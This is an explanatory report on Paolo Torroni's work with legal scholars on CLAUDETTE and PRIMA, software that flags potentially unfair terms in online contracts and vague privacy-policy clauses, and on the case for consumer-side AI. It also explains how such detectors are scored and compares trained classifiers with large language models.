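# Paolo Torroni on AI for consumer empowerment and trustworthy legal text analysis

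## Who is Paolo Torroni, and what problem in consumer law does his work address?

Paolo Torroni is a computer scientist at the University of Bologna, where he heads the Language Technologies Lab, a research group on the computer analysis of language. Since 2017 he has worked with a group of mostly legal scholars on software that looks for unfair terms in online contracts. Their best-known program, CLAUDETTE (from "automated CLAUse DETectEr"), checks the terms of service of websites and apps and marks sentences that may not bind consumers under European law. Torroni and his co-authors also argue that consumers need their own AI to counterbalance the AI of the companies they deal with.

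### A computer scientist among lawyers

Torroni received his doctorate from Bologna in 2002 with a dissertation on logic-based multi-agent systems, in which several programs reason by explicit rules and interact. According to his *Curriculum vitae*, he also spent several periods abroad between 2000 and 2003, mainly at Imperial College London, where he worked with Francesca Toni and Fariba Sadri. He became an assistant professor at Bologna in 2005 and an associate professor in 2015. His University of Bologna staff page, *Paolo Torroni*, lists more than 180 publications and gives his main fields as natural language processing, multi-agent systems and computational logic. The Language Technologies Lab's *People* page also lists argumentation mining as a speciality. This is the automatic extraction of claims, and the reasons given for them, from ordinary text. Court judgments contain many of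 both, and according to the University of Bologna's *Projects* page, the lab ran the argument-mining work in ADELE, a European project on judicial decisions.

The legal knowledge comes from his collaborators. Giovanni Sartor is a full professor of legal informatics, the study of computing in law, at Bologna, and has also worked at the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate research institute near Florence. Francesca Lagioia, an associate professor in the same field, has also divided her time between Bologna and the EUI. Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz is a lawyer at the EUI. Przemysław Pałka, previously at the EUI and Yale Law School, teaches law at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. Marco Lippi, the other computer scientist in the core group, specialises in machine learning and moved from Modena to Florence. Most of these posts are listed on the *Team* page of PRIMA, a later project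 on privacy policies with Sartor as principal investigator. Of the seven people named on the main CLAUDETTE paper, only Lippi and Torroni worked in engineering or computing departments.

### Contracts that nobody reads

Anyone who opens an account or installs an app accepts its terms of service, the standard contract for using it, but few people read them. Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018), in *CLAUDETTE*, cite an estimate that reading privacy policies alone, the companion documents on personal data, would take each internet user more than 200 hours a year. Reading the terms would not help much anyway, since users must accept the whole contract or do without the service. Lippi, Contissa and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer Protection Requires Artificial Intelligence*, give these two facts together as the reason the law limits what such documents may contain.

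In the European Union the main constraint is the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), on unfair terms in consumer contracts, which is still in force with later amendments. Under Article 3 a term is unfair if it meets two conditions:

1. The parties did not negotiate it individually.
2. It tilts the rights and duties under the contract significantly against the consumer, in a way that good faith does not allow.

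Terms of service meet the first condition almost by definition, but deciding whether they meet the second takes judgement. An annex to the directive gives a non-exhaustive list of terms that may be unfair, and the EU Court of Justice has given further guidance in a few dozen judgments. Typical examples are terms that oblige the consumer to sue in a distant country or free the company from liability for gross negligence.

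Under Article 6, an unfair term does not bind the consumer, even one who clicked "I agree", but the rest of the contract still applies if it can survive without the term. A company cannot avoid this rule by choosing the law of a country outside the EU if the contract has a close connection with a member state. Member states must also provide effective means to stop companies from continuing to use unfair terms, as the European Commission's *Unfair contract terms* page explains.

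There are two ways to enforce these rules. One is individual control, in which a consumer goes to court and the judge disregards the unfair term, even if the consumer has not raised the point. But most consumers never sue, and a term that is not legally binding still influences people who believe it is. A customer who reads that the company owes nothing for lost data will probably not ask for compensation.

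The other way is abstract control, which does not require an injured customer. A consumer organisation or public agency challenges the wording itself, before a court or in an administrative procedure, and can have it removed for everybody. Countries differ on details such as how far agencies and private organisations take part and whether the company risks a fine. In *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection*, Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues (2025) regard this route as more promising than it used to be because the EU has since given agencies the power to fine violators, but they add that the agencies are continuously understaffed.

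That shortage is the practical problem behind CLAUDETTE. In *The Force Awakens*, Lippi, Contissa and colleagues (2020) report that all the big online platforms use unfair terms, and suggest this may be because the agencies lack the resources to analyse every contract thoroughly. Agencies have only rarely joined forces against one platform, as they did with Airbnb in 2018. The finding about the platforms rests on the team's own legal reading, and a court might disagree about particular terms. However, Marco Loos and Joasia Luzak, two legal scholars outside the team, had already found in 2016 that unfair terms were widely used.

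Before an agency can begin proceedings, its lawyers must choose and collect the contracts, search them for suspicious clauses, assess whether those clauses are unfair, and draft the case files. CLAUDETTE is meant to do only the search. A senior lawyer would then read the flagged clauses instead of the whole contract, and would still make the legal assessment.

The word "potentially" in the project's usual phrase, "potentially unfair", reflects legal uncertainty about some types of clause. The Court of Justice has ruled against clauses that take disputes away from the consumer's home courts, for instance in the *Océano* case. But for others, such as a company's right to change the contract on its own, Lippi and colleagues could cite examples in the annex but no judgment of the Court when they wrote the CLAUDETTE paper, so a challenge to such a clause might fail. A clause's wording may also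 not be enough to show whether it is unfair. A right for either side to end the contract at will looks even-handed, but the consumer may lose an email address or a library of purchased apps when the contract ends.

### The same clause in the United States

Amazon's terms of service show how much depends on the jurisdiction. They provide that disputes, except small claims, will be "resolved by binding arbitration, rather than in court", which means that a private decision-maker replaces the judge. The next sentence invokes the Federal Arbitration Act, the US statute under which courts generally enforce agreements to arbitrate.

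The CLAUDETTE team labelled the clause potentially unfair. They would have labelled it clearly unfair if it had placed the arbitration outside the consumer's state of residence or let the arbitrator decide by discretion instead of law. They counted an arbitration clause as fair only if arbitration was fully optional, and the fifty contracts they studied contained no such clause. According to Panarelli and colleagues, American law generally upholds mandatory arbitration clauses. When a US court does consider the consumer's position, a right to opt out can favour upholding the clause; Lippi and colleagues cite a 2017 appeals court decision involving Uber. The same clause may therefore be enforceable against a customer in Seattle but not one in Bologna, so a program that detects unfair terms has to apply a particular body of law.

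### How a program finds a term, and how researchers score it

To find unfair terms, a program called a classifier splits a contract into sentences and gives each one a label, such as "potentially unfair: arbitration" or "not unfair". It learns from training data, here sentences that lawyers have already labelled, rather than from hand-written rules. During training, the
program adjusts itself until its labels match the lawyers' as closely as possible. Researchers then test it on contracts that were not used in training.

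This report discusses two kinds of language model. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a neural network that first learns general patterns of language by guessing hidden words in a large body of text. Researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. Legal-BERT is a version for legal text. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are usually far larger and generate text. A user can get labels from them without further training by describing the task in a written prompt, either with no worked examples ("zero-shot") or with a few ("few-shot").

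The choice between them matters in practice for a consumer body with a small budget. Lawyers take a long time to label data sets, which become outdated as companies reword their contracts. Large models can work without labelled data, but Panarelli and colleagues point out that these models often need a lot of computing power and that some of the best must be paid for.

In the CLAUDETTE tests, only 11% of the sentences were unfair, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right 89% of the time. Researchers therefore score programs on precision, the share of flagged sentences that are unfair, and recall, the share of unfair sentences that the program flags. If a contract has 20 unfair sentences out of 200, and a program flags 25 sentences, 15 of them correctly, its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

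The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.67. The harmonic mean is used because it stays low whenever either figure is low. Lippi and colleagues calculated the scores of a program that flags every sentence. Its recall was perfect, but its precision was about 12%, so its F1 was only 0.22. An ordinary average would have given that useless program 0.56.

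There are two ways to calculate a single F1 score across several categories of unfair term. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common categories dominate. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. If a program finds 90 of 100 liability terms with 10 false alarms, but only 3 of 10 arbitration terms with 3 false alarms, its micro-F1 is 0.86 and its macro-F1 is 0.64. Macro-F1 is more useful to someone who cares about arbitration.

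The gap can be large. Panarelli and colleagues quote earlier results on LexGLUE, a set of standard tests for legal language software that includes the CLAUDETTE task. The scores below are percentages. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an early ChatGPT model, now long outdated.

| System | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no examples | 41.4 | 22.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, a few examples | 64.7 | 32.5 |
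| Models trained on labelled data | 96.0 | 83.0 |

Giving the chatbot a few examples raised its micro-F1 by 23 points but its macro-F1 by only 10, which suggests that most of the gain came in the common categories. Macro-averages are not always comparable across papers, because Lippi and colleagues averaged their main detection results over contracts rather than categories and also called the result a macro-average.

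### The projects, and whose views they represent

CLAUDETTE started in 2017 at the EUI's Law Department. Alvisi (2023) credits its creation to a team led by Sartor and Micklitz. Torroni's lab contributed language technology and worked on the detection tool. In 2018 the group extended the work to privacy policies in a study funded by BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations. CLAUDETTE and a second EUI project, ARTSY, funded the 2019 comment on consumer protection. PRIMA ("PRivacy Infringements Machine-Advice") then took up the automated assessment of privacy policies in Italy. Its final conference was on 12 January 2026, according to the Language Technologies Lab's *Project* (2026) page.

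The general case for consumer-side AI appears mainly in two position papers, the 2019 comment with seven authors and *The Force Awakens* with eight. Lippi is listed first in both and the others follow alphabetically, so Torroni's last place does not imply that he was the senior author, the way it would in many sciences. Neither paper indicates who contributed which idea, so the arguments in each belong to all its authors.

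No interview appears to be available, in English or Italian, in which Torroni sets out these views alone. The closest source is an online seminar held on 17 June 2020. The University of Bologna's notice, *The right AIs for the rights of citizens* (2020), names him as the only speaker, but the slides list Lagioia, Lippi and Torroni (2020). He probably presented the first half, since its file name includes "Paolo", though its content closely follows *The Force Awakens*.

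Similar work by people around him is not evidence of his opinion either. Lagioia and Sartor made much the same case to Italian readers in *L'intelligenza artificiale per i diritti dei cittadini* (2020), which Torroni did not co-write. Lippi, Lagioia, Sartor, Pałka and Andrea Galassi, who is from Torroni's department, co-wrote the 2025 comparison by Panarelli and colleagues, but Torroni did not.

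## Why do Torroni, Sartor and Lippi say consumers need AI of their own?

The short answer is that companies already have it. In their position papers of 2019 and 2020, Torroni and his co-authors start from the fact that sellers use AI to study and influence their customers, and conclude that the customers need AI to push back. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. AI increases the power of sellers over consumers.
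2. New law is necessary but insufficient, because consumers and agencies often cannot act on the rights and powers they have.
3. What keeps economic power in check is an opposing power.
4. Therefore, since AI now strengthens the sellers, the opposing side needs AI too.

In *The Force Awakens*, Lippi and colleagues say that the purpose of the software is to overcome the difficulties that consumers and agencies have in enforcing the law. They do not want it to replace the law.

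### Who benefits when companies use AI?

Sellers had more information and bargaining power than buyers long before AI. According to Lippi and colleagues, AI has made some old risks worse and created new ones. Companies can target advertisements at moments when a person is vulnerable, exclude certain groups from an offer, or use pricing programs that end up colluding. Lippi and colleagues mention reports that Facebook allowed the targeting of teenagers who felt "overwhelmed" or "useless". Personalisation also makes misconduct harder to catch, because only the advertiser and the recipient know what appeared on one person's phone, whereas anyone can check a newspaper advertisement.

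These are mostly risks, and the authors do not try to measure how much power AI has added. Sartor and three co-authors were more cautious in the ARTSY Project's *Consumer Law in the Age of AI*, writing that nobody could readily tell how common advanced price discrimination (charging customers different prices for reasons unrelated to cost) was. One large online marketplace had reportedly stopped the practice after customers protested.

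Lippi and colleagues accept that consumers also gain a good deal from corporate AI, often without paying, for instance through search engines and translation tools. But they ask who benefits from a particular use of AI, and they compare two cases. In the first, a consumer sees a personalised advertisement for a book she might enjoy, and buys it. She and the seller both benefit, though she gives up some personal data. In the second, an AI assistant warns her that an advertisement may be unfair, which benefits her but not the seller. Only the warning is what they call consumer-empowering AI. The same two cases appear on the slides for the June 2020 seminar by Lagioia and colleagues, under the question "Who benefits from AI?", in the half that Torroni probably presented.

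The reply is good enough against this objection, since a free search engine does nothing for a customer who wants to contest a contract. But it is too strict as a definition, because the authors also count price comparison as empowerment, and price comparison is good for the cheapest seller. A better test is whether the software serves the buyer or the seller when their interests conflict.

### Rights that exist only on paper

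Lippi and colleagues noted in the CLAUDETTE paper that somebody in every EU country has the authority, in principle, to challenge unfair terms. Yet such terms stay in use. *Memory networks for consumer protection* (2020), which Torroni co-wrote, covers 100 contracts of major online platforms. Potentially unfair arbitration clauses appeared in 43, and every other type of clause studied appeared in at least 83.

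Pałka, Pałosz and colleagues (2024), in *A dataset on the contents of 100 terms of service*, examined a different set of 100 contracts. They downloaded the versions that applied to EU consumers, in Poland on 22 February 2022, and two annotators read each contract independently. The contracts averaged 7,481 words, about half an hour's reading, and the longest had 34,391. The median contract referred the reader to three other documents and had five clauses that the annotators considered unclear. At least a quarter of the contracts had eight or more such clauses, and companies with headquarters in the United States had the most.

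An unclear clause is not necessarily unfair. Pałka and colleagues also chose widely recognised platforms instead of drawing a random sample, and they settled disagreements between the two annotators by discussion without calculating how often they had agreed. The study is not wholly independent evidence for the position papers, since Pałka co-wrote both, though Torroni had no part in the study. Still, the 1993 directive requires plain, intelligible language, and nearly three decades later many of the best-known platforms were not providing it.

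Lippi and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of staff at the agencies and to consumers' lack of knowledge, both of the law and of what companies do. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people withdraw their consent to data processing at any time, but that right is of no use to someone who has never heard of it. Even customers who read a privacy policy cannot check whether the company follows it.

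Legal reform could also help consumers, and the consumer federation BEUC continues to press for it. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) puts the financial harm from unfair practices at 7.9 billion euros or more a year, and its recommendations include adjusting the burden of proof for consumers. *Consumer Law as a Tool to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a chapter in a book that Micklitz and Sartor co-edited, aims to empower consumers through legal principles, for example that they should be able to contest an AI system's output and trace how it came about.

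None of this contradicts the position papers, since Torroni, Sartor and Lippi agree that the law may need to change. A new right to contest a decision would support their point, because it would be one more right that people have to know about and use. The burden of proof is a harder case for them, because if the company had to prove that it had acted fairly, consumers could use their existing rights more easily without AI. The second premise is therefore right that rules do not enforce themselves, but it understates how far procedural law can help.

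### From Galbraith to AI

The idea of countervailing power comes from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. In the 2019 comment, Lippi and colleagues quote his view that "an opposing exercise of power is the principal solvent of economic power". They add that when AI boosts traders' power, the countervailing power needs AI support too.

Sartor (2020) gives his own version of the argument in *New aspects and challenges in consumer protection*, a study for the European Parliament's consumer protection committee. He writes that a few powerful intermediaries came to control both the services and the data, although a 2003 cover of *The Economist* had celebrated the internet for making the consumer king. He compares this with industrial society, where workers' and consumers' movements helped limit the excesses of the market, and he expects citizens' organisations with AI tools to do something similar.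 He calls this a partial remedy, which is a more modest claim than the title of the 2019 comment, *Consumer Protection Requires Artificial Intelligence*.

The comparison with workers is weak in one respect, because a union can call a strike, while a consumer who learns that a clause is unfair can still only take the contract or leave it. Lippi and colleagues say that consumers cannot negotiate these documents, which raises the question of how the information helps them. Part of their answer is to pass it on to somebody who can act. They write that consumers alone could not make full use of AI tools, and they call for further software to connect them with NGOs and supervisory authorities, and possibly to support class actions. The other part is that consumers can exercise some rights without negotiating, simply by sending a message.

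That answer is enough when the law forbids the term or gives the consumer a way out. When an unfavourable term is lawful, even a well-informed consumer can only complain in public or go elsewhere, and a dominant platform may have no real competitor.

### Three routes to empowerment

Lippi and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could help. One is oversight, or checking whether companies obey the law. In an "ad-watch" campaign, for example, volunteers would let software record the advertisements on their devices, and image-recognition programs would then search for aggressive or discriminatory ones. Lippi and colleagues knew of no such system for images or video in 2020. For apps, other researchers had already built MAPS and AppTrans, which check whether an app's actual data sharing matches its privacy policy.

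AI could also make rights easier to exercise. Someone who buys goods online in the EU generally has 14 days to change her mind, and a program could tell her so before the time runs out.

The remaining route is to help consumers in ways that go beyond their legal rights, such as comparing prices or digesting large numbers of product reviews. It also includes publicising practices that are lawful in some countries but that people find unacceptable. The authors cite the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data for political campaigns, and say that public pressure might still have some influence on a company that has broken no law. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (2025), a later project by another team, also goes beyond the categories of EU law. The team searches shopping websites on a large scale for unfavourable financial terms, and leaves a detailed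 classification of unfair legal terms for future work.

### An app for consumers and a crawler for agencies

As an example of such a tool, Lippi and colleagues imagine an app that reads the terms of service and privacy policies its user accepts. It could be useful for a contract they quote elsewhere in the paper, the January 2019 terms of the meditation app Headspace. These contained an arbitration agreement, but customers could opt out by writing to the company within 30 days with their name, their address, the email address of their account and an unequivocal statement that they wanted to opt out. After that, neither side could force the other to arbitrate.

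For a Headspace customer, the imagined app would work like this:

1. It imports the contract when she signs up.
2. It finds the arbitration clause and the passage that allows her to opt out.
3. It tells her about both and offers to send the opt-out.
4. If she agrees, it sends Headspace a notice with the necessary details before the deadline.

She could also set it to opt out of arbitration every time. This is Torroni, Sartor and Lippi's most convincing example, because she needs neither a lawyer nor the company's consent. The benefit would be greatest in the United States, where courts generally enforce arbitration clauses.

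The right to opt out can help the clause survive in an American court, and it does the company little harm as long as hardly anyone uses it. If an app began to send opt-outs by the thousand, however, the company might insist on a signed letter or remove the option. The joint papers do not address this problem. Sartor comes closer in his study for the Parliament, where he recommends preventing service providers from blocking legitimate tools for exercising consumer rights. That would stop a company from blocking the app from its website, but probably not from rewriting the contract.

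In another of the authors' examples, the app detects five potentially unfair clauses and offers to send the data to the supervisory authority. This example is less convincing, because an understaffed authority would struggle to handle reports of the same five clauses from a million users who had switched on automatic complaints. Somebody would have to group the reports first. In 2019 the authors listed processing such reports on a large scale as a research task, but they do not explain who would do it.

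For standard contracts, their other proposal makes more sense. A crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, would collect all the terms of service and privacy policies in use in a country. Software would scan them, and lawyers would assess the results. The agency would need only one copy of each contract and no information about individual consumers. If the software were accurate enough, the lawyers could review far more companies' contracts than they do now.

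The European Commission has tried something similar on a small scale. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission referred to an assessment in which an experimental language-processing tool examined the terms and privacy policies of 35 websites: 15 e-commerce sites, 15 online platforms and five sites belonging to small operators such as influencers. The problems it identified included companies' rights to end or amend the contract on their own, and clauses on jurisdiction and choice of law, which are much the same types of clause that CLAUDETTE looks for.

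Lippi and colleagues also suggest a "consumer dashboard", a shared platform that an NGO might run. It would collect all the information needed for individual or collective action against companies. They admit that the platform would hold huge amounts of often sensitive data and would be a new threat to privacy. They reply that research on privacy by design (building safeguards into a system from the start) shows that protection is possible. In a footnote they add that they "want to believe" a civic-minded project would benefit from privacy-enhancing techniques.

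This is more a hope than an answer. Good intentions do not protect a database from theft, and the authors do not say who would supervise the NGO or how long it could keep the data. The risk depends on the task. Contracts are public documents, so a platform that dealt only with unfair terms could manage with little personal data. An ad-watch campaign is much riskier, because the advertisements a person receives can reveal her health, debts or politics.

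### Who would pay for it?

In 2019, Lippi and colleagues asked why there were so few of these tools if they were useful and feasible. They gave two main reasons, a lack of cooperation between disciplines and a lack of investment. They wrote that private operators did not have enough incentive to develop consumer-friendly technology. Even a right to class actions or punitive damages, which a court awards to punish the offender, would probably not bring in enough money to justify the investment.

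In 2020 they gave more detail on the obstacles, writing that labelling is slow, much of the data is not public, and consumer organisations seldom have the technical expertise. They recommend combining machine learning with legal knowledge, which requires both lawyers and computer scientists. They therefore want initial funding from governments and foundations, programmes that bring research centres together with public administrations, and incentives for start-ups. Seminar slides by Lagioia and colleagues give the need to fund interdisciplinary research as the last in a list of challenges.

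The authors would be natural candidates for such grants, and they give no figures on costs or demand. Their own list of consumer-empowering technologies includes anti-spam software, which email companies provide without public subsidy. Those companies lose no business by filtering spam, because spammers are not their customers. The funding argument is more persuasive for tools that work against the interests of the companies that would have to supply them. This is also true of the crawler, because when an agency gets an unfair term removed, every customer benefits, including those who paid nothing, so hardly anyone has a reason to fund the crawler alone.

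The market for personal assistants has changed a lot since the position papers came out. AI agents, programs that can browse the web and carry out tasks for their users, were not yet on sale then, but OpenAI now offers one to its paying subscribers. Torroni and his co-authors have not made the comparison that follows.

Such an agent, if it can also send email, has the basic abilities needed for the Headspace opt-out, and OpenAI expects people to pay for it. The claim that the commercial sector would not fund the technology was therefore too broad. But companies may still have little reason to develop the uses that the authors care about most. When an agent buys a book for its user, the seller also gains, as with the personalised advertisement. An agent would be stronger evidence against the claim if it warned its user about an unfair advertisement without being asked, or offered to report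 its own maker's terms of service to an authority.

A company that earns most of its money from advertisers, as Meta does, has an obvious conflict of interest when it offers such an agent. OpenAI's subscribers pay the company directly, so it has a reason to keep them happy, but it may also want good relations with the shops where its agents spend the subscribers' money. Sartor and his co-authors in the ARTSY Project had already called it a realistic concern that personal digital assistants could deprive consumers of agency and distort markets, although they stressed that much would depend on the circumstances.

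A consumer organisation might be able to build a service on a commercial agent. That could cost much less than developing the whole system, but the organisation would still have to pay for lawyers and maintenance, and it would depend on a company whose contracts it might have to challenge.

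## How well can software find unfair terms and vague privacy clauses?

Software trained on lawyers' labels finds about four in five potentially unfair sentences in English-language terms of service, and about four in five of its flags are correct. CLAUDETTE reached that level in 2019 with fairly simple methods. Privacy policies are harder to analyse because the software has to detect what a sentence leaves out, and because the team has labelled far fewer of them.

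### How CLAUDETTE works

For the 2019 study, Lippi and colleagues took the terms of service of 50 online platforms, including Airbnb, Facebook and Netflix, and built the detector in four steps:

1. Legal experts marked every passage that fell into one of eight categories: jurisdiction, choice of law, limitation of liability, the company's right to change the contract, its right to end it, its right to remove the user's content, arbitration, and acceptance of the contract merely by using the service.
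2. They graded each marked passage as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair.
3. Classifiers learned to tell sentences in the two unfair grades from all the others.
4. In a new contract, the finished program highlights the sentences it classifies as unfair and names the likeliest category for each.

The experts graded clauses by written rules. For example, a clause that let a company close an account for stated reasons was potentially unfair, while one that let it close an account at any time for no reason was clearly unfair. Lawyers who apply such rules still sometimes disagree. In *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages*, Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues (2024) quote a Cohen's kappa of 0.871 for CLAUDETTE's labellers. This measure of agreement corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

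The most successful classifiers were support vector machines, an older technique that relied mostly on the words and word pairs in each sentence. Pairs such as "sole discretion", "any time" and "reserves the" were among the strongest signs of unfairness. Neural networks did slightly worse, possibly because 50 contracts were too little training data. The best result came from a vote among five classifiers, which had 82.8% precision and 79.8% recall on contracts not used in training. The public website, where users paste in a contract, ran a faster version with 80.6% precision and 77.9% recall.

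Stock phrases can mislead such a program. When Galassi and colleagues trained similar classifiers on German, Italian and Polish contracts, the classifiers wrongly flagged some clauses that let users delete their own uploads at any time. These clauses are worded much like unfair clauses that let a company remove content, but they give the right to the consumer.

Whether a sentence is unfair can also depend on the sentences around it. Dropbox's terms required disputes to go to court in San Francisco. The experts graded that clause as clearly unfair, but the next passage made an exception for people whose local law lets them sue at home. A program that classifies one sentence at a time will flag the first passage and miss the exception.

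### What 80% means for one contract

The team has since enlarged the collection to 142 contracts and added a ninth category, for terms that make the privacy policy part of the contract. Panarelli and colleagues count 37,895 sentences in the collection, of which 3,049 are potentially or clearly unfair. The average contract has about 267 sentences, 21 of them unfair. At 80% precision and recall, a program would find about 17 of those 21 and wrongly flag about four fair ones.

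A lawyer at a consumer agency would then have 21 sentences to read instead of 267, and could soon discard the false alarms. The missed clauses are a bigger problem, since the lawyer can find them only by reading everything else. An agency deciding whether to pursue a company can probably accept that, because 17 suspicious clauses are plenty to start from. But a consumer who wants to know whether she has agreed to arbitration needs one particular clause, which may be among the four the software missed. Some categories are also easier to detect than others. The best 2019 system found 89.7% of the jurisdiction clauses but only 76.6% of those on unilateral change.

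In these figures, a flag counts as correct if it matches the experts' label, not a court's finding. The labelling rules treat every clause in five of the nine categories as at least potentially unfair. These categories are changing the contract, ending it, removing content, acceptance by use, and including the privacy policy, and they supply more than half of the unfair labels in the collection of 142. For them, the program only has to recognise what a sentence is about, which is much easier than deciding whether it makes the contract unfair to the consumer. This does little harm if a lawyer makes that decision afterwards, but a consumer could easily mistake the flag for a finding that the clause is unfair.

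### Trained classifiers against language models

Panarelli and colleagues used the larger collection to test whether large language models could replace classifiers that need thousands of labelled sentences. They compared eight trained classifiers with seven language models, using 85 contracts for training, 35 for tuning and 22 for the final test. They tried three ways of putting the question to the language models:

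- **Single prompt:** the model sees the definitions of all nine categories and lists those under which the sentence is unfair.
- **Multi-prompt:** the model answers nine separate yes-or-no questions, one for each category, with or without eight worked examples.
- **Pipeline:** the model first answers nine questions about whether the sentence concerns a given subject. Only if it does, a second question asks whether the sentence is unfair.

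The pipeline worked best for nearly every model. Qwen-32B, the strongest, had a macro-F1 of 49 with the single prompt, at most 61 with separate questions and 72 with the pipeline. Panarelli and colleagues explain that the language models tended to call sentences unfair even when the sentences were unrelated to any of the categories, and the first round of questions filters these out. The pipeline also suits the labelling rules, because in five categories a sentence's topic alone determines its label.

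The table shows the best classifier, the method from the original CLAUDETTE, and three language models with the pipeline.

| System | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Custom Legal-BERT, trained | 95.9 | 77.9 |
| Support vector machine, trained | 94.9 | 61.0 |
| Qwen-32B | 95 | 72 |
| Nemo-12B | 94 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 74 | 29 |

Almost every system looks excellent on micro-F1 because the test treats "fair" as a tenth category, and about 92% of the sentences belong to it. A program that flagged nothing would score about 92 on micro-F1 but below 10 on macro-F1. The support vector machine is only one point behind Legal-BERT on micro-F1 but 17 points behind on macro-F1, because its average recall across the categories was 52.4%.

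Even the macro-F1 scores are slightly inflated, because they include the easy "fair" category. The average F1 over the nine unfair categories alone is about 76 for Legal-BERT and 69 for Qwen. Both systems scored 93 on choice of law, but on arbitration Legal-BERT scored only 56 and Qwen 48. Arbitration clauses appear in only 53 of the 142 contracts, so the classifiers had few examples to learn from. Smaller language models also often mistook procedural sentences for unfair terms, such as one in Headspace's terms that only names the association that will handle the arbitration.

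The trained classifiers have an even bigger advantage in speed. On the team's two graphics cards, Legal-BERT needed one or two milliseconds per sentence, after 17 minutes of training, while the language models needed between one and five seconds. The difference is tolerable for a single contract, but not for the national crawler that Torroni and his co-authors proposed. At one second per sentence, a language model would take a month to process 10,000 average contracts on those two cards, while Legal-BERT would take at most 90 minutes. An organisation with enough money could avoid the wait by renting more computers.

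Panarelli and colleagues conclude that BERT-based models remain superior "at this stage". That is a fair conclusion about the models they set out to study, which a consumer organisation could run on its own modest equipment. It does not extend to language models in general, because the largest one they tested had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they had to compress it to fit their hardware. Performance also tended to rise with size, except that Codestral-22B, which the team describes as trained mostly on computer code, did worse than some smaller models.

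Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Text to Trust*, tested five commercial OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on sentences from the original 50 contracts. The prompt listed the kinds of unfair term but gave no examples. The models found 89% to 92% of the unfair sentences, more than CLAUDETTE did in 2019, but well over half of their flags were false alarms. The best of them, o3-mini, had a precision of 43% and an F1 of 58%. A BERT model the team trained scored 89% on both precision and recall.

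BERT's real lead over the OpenAI models is probably much smaller. The published percentages are consistent only if about half of BERT's test sentences were unfair, while the OpenAI models were tested with the natural share of about 11%. BERT therefore had relatively few fair sentences to flag by mistake. If it wrongly flagged fair sentences at the same rate in ordinary contracts, its precision would fall to about 50% and its F1 to about 64, only six points above o3-mini.

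OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these results are a poor guide to what a commercial model can do now. A new test would need fresh contracts, because CLAUDETTE's labels have been on the web for years and a recent model may have been trained on them.

### Other languages, other laws and old labels

Most of this work is in English, but the EU has 24 official languages, and consumer bodies usually work in their own languages. In 2021 Torroni and others published a set of 25 contracts in English, German, Italian and Polish. Galassi and colleagues, without Torroni, doubled it to 50 contracts per language and asked whether lawyers must relabel contracts for each language.

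Software can find unfair terms in other languages without training labels in each language, provided the translation is good. A classifier trained on German labels had an F1 of 0.638 on German contracts. Translating the contracts with Google Translate and using the English classifier gave 0.677. Translation also scored slightly higher for Italian and Polish. With an older, weaker translation program, all three scores dropped to between 0.51 and 0.54. The scores are low overall, partly because the researchers chose a simple classifier to compare strategies rather than to get the highest possible scores.

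However, translating a contract does not replace collecting the local version. Spotify's English terms made the privacy policy part of the agreement, but the corresponding German sentence left it out. An agency in Berlin that checked only the English version would object to a term that German customers never accepted.

*Predicting potentially unfair clauses in Chilean terms of services* (2025) covers 50 Spanish-language contracts under Chilean law, with 20 classes of clause. The best macro-F1 scores were between 79 and 89 for detecting the clauses and between 60 and 70 for sorting them into classes. The method evidently works outside Europe, but a different legal system needs new legal analysis and new labels.

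Labels also become outdated as companies reword their contracts. The CLAUDETTE team began downloading its contracts in 2017, and the first 50 include the terms of musical.ly, an app that is now part of TikTok. Panarelli and colleagues also list changes in legislation as a problem for future work. Any change in wording can lower the detection rate.

### Vague clauses in privacy policies

In the group's first attempt at privacy policies, researchers at the EUI analysed those of only 14 companies, including Google, Amazon and Uber, and used the analysis to train CLAUDETTE to assess compliance with the GDPR (BEUC, *Artificial intelligence meets GDPR*, 2018). The results in the full study, BEUC's *Claudette meets GDPR* (2018), were preliminary.

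PRIMA continued this work with a three-part standard. A policy should contain all the information that the GDPR requires, describe only lawful processing, and use clear language. Giulia Grundler and six colleagues, including Torroni, published the project's main technical study in 2024 at JURIX, a conference on legal AI. It addresses one part of the first requirement, whether a policy fully states which categories of data the company collects. *Detecting Vague Clauses in Privacy Policies* (Lagioia, Torroni and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides for PRIMA's final conference, describes the study.

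The team labelled 30 English policies, and two people independently labelled ten of them. A clause counted as sufficiently informative only if it used concrete terms or gave a complete list. Airbnb's clause on the user's "interactions with the Airbnb Platform" passed because, although that phrase is vague, the sentence then limits it to bookings the user has made. TikTok's clause on "information about how you engage with the Platform" failed because it continues with "including" and a list of examples, which leaves room for other information.

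The researchers divided the problem into six tasks, such as finding the clauses about data categories, deciding whether each is informative enough, and sorting the data into 30 kinds. They trained two BERT-type models, Legal-BERT and DistilRoBERTa, and prompted two language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1. The trained models did best in every task except sorting the data into kinds. There they reached a macro-F1 of only 0.42 and 0.40 and failed completely on kinds with few or no training examples. Gemini did better on that task even when given only the names of the 30 kinds.

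This suggests using trained classifiers for common clauses and language models for rare ones. But the final test was very small, with only six policies (a fifth of the 30), and both language models are now outdated. Grundler, Galassi and Torroni also studied Italian policies in *Detecting Vague Clauses in Italian Privacy Policies*, using both types of model and cross-lingual techniques.

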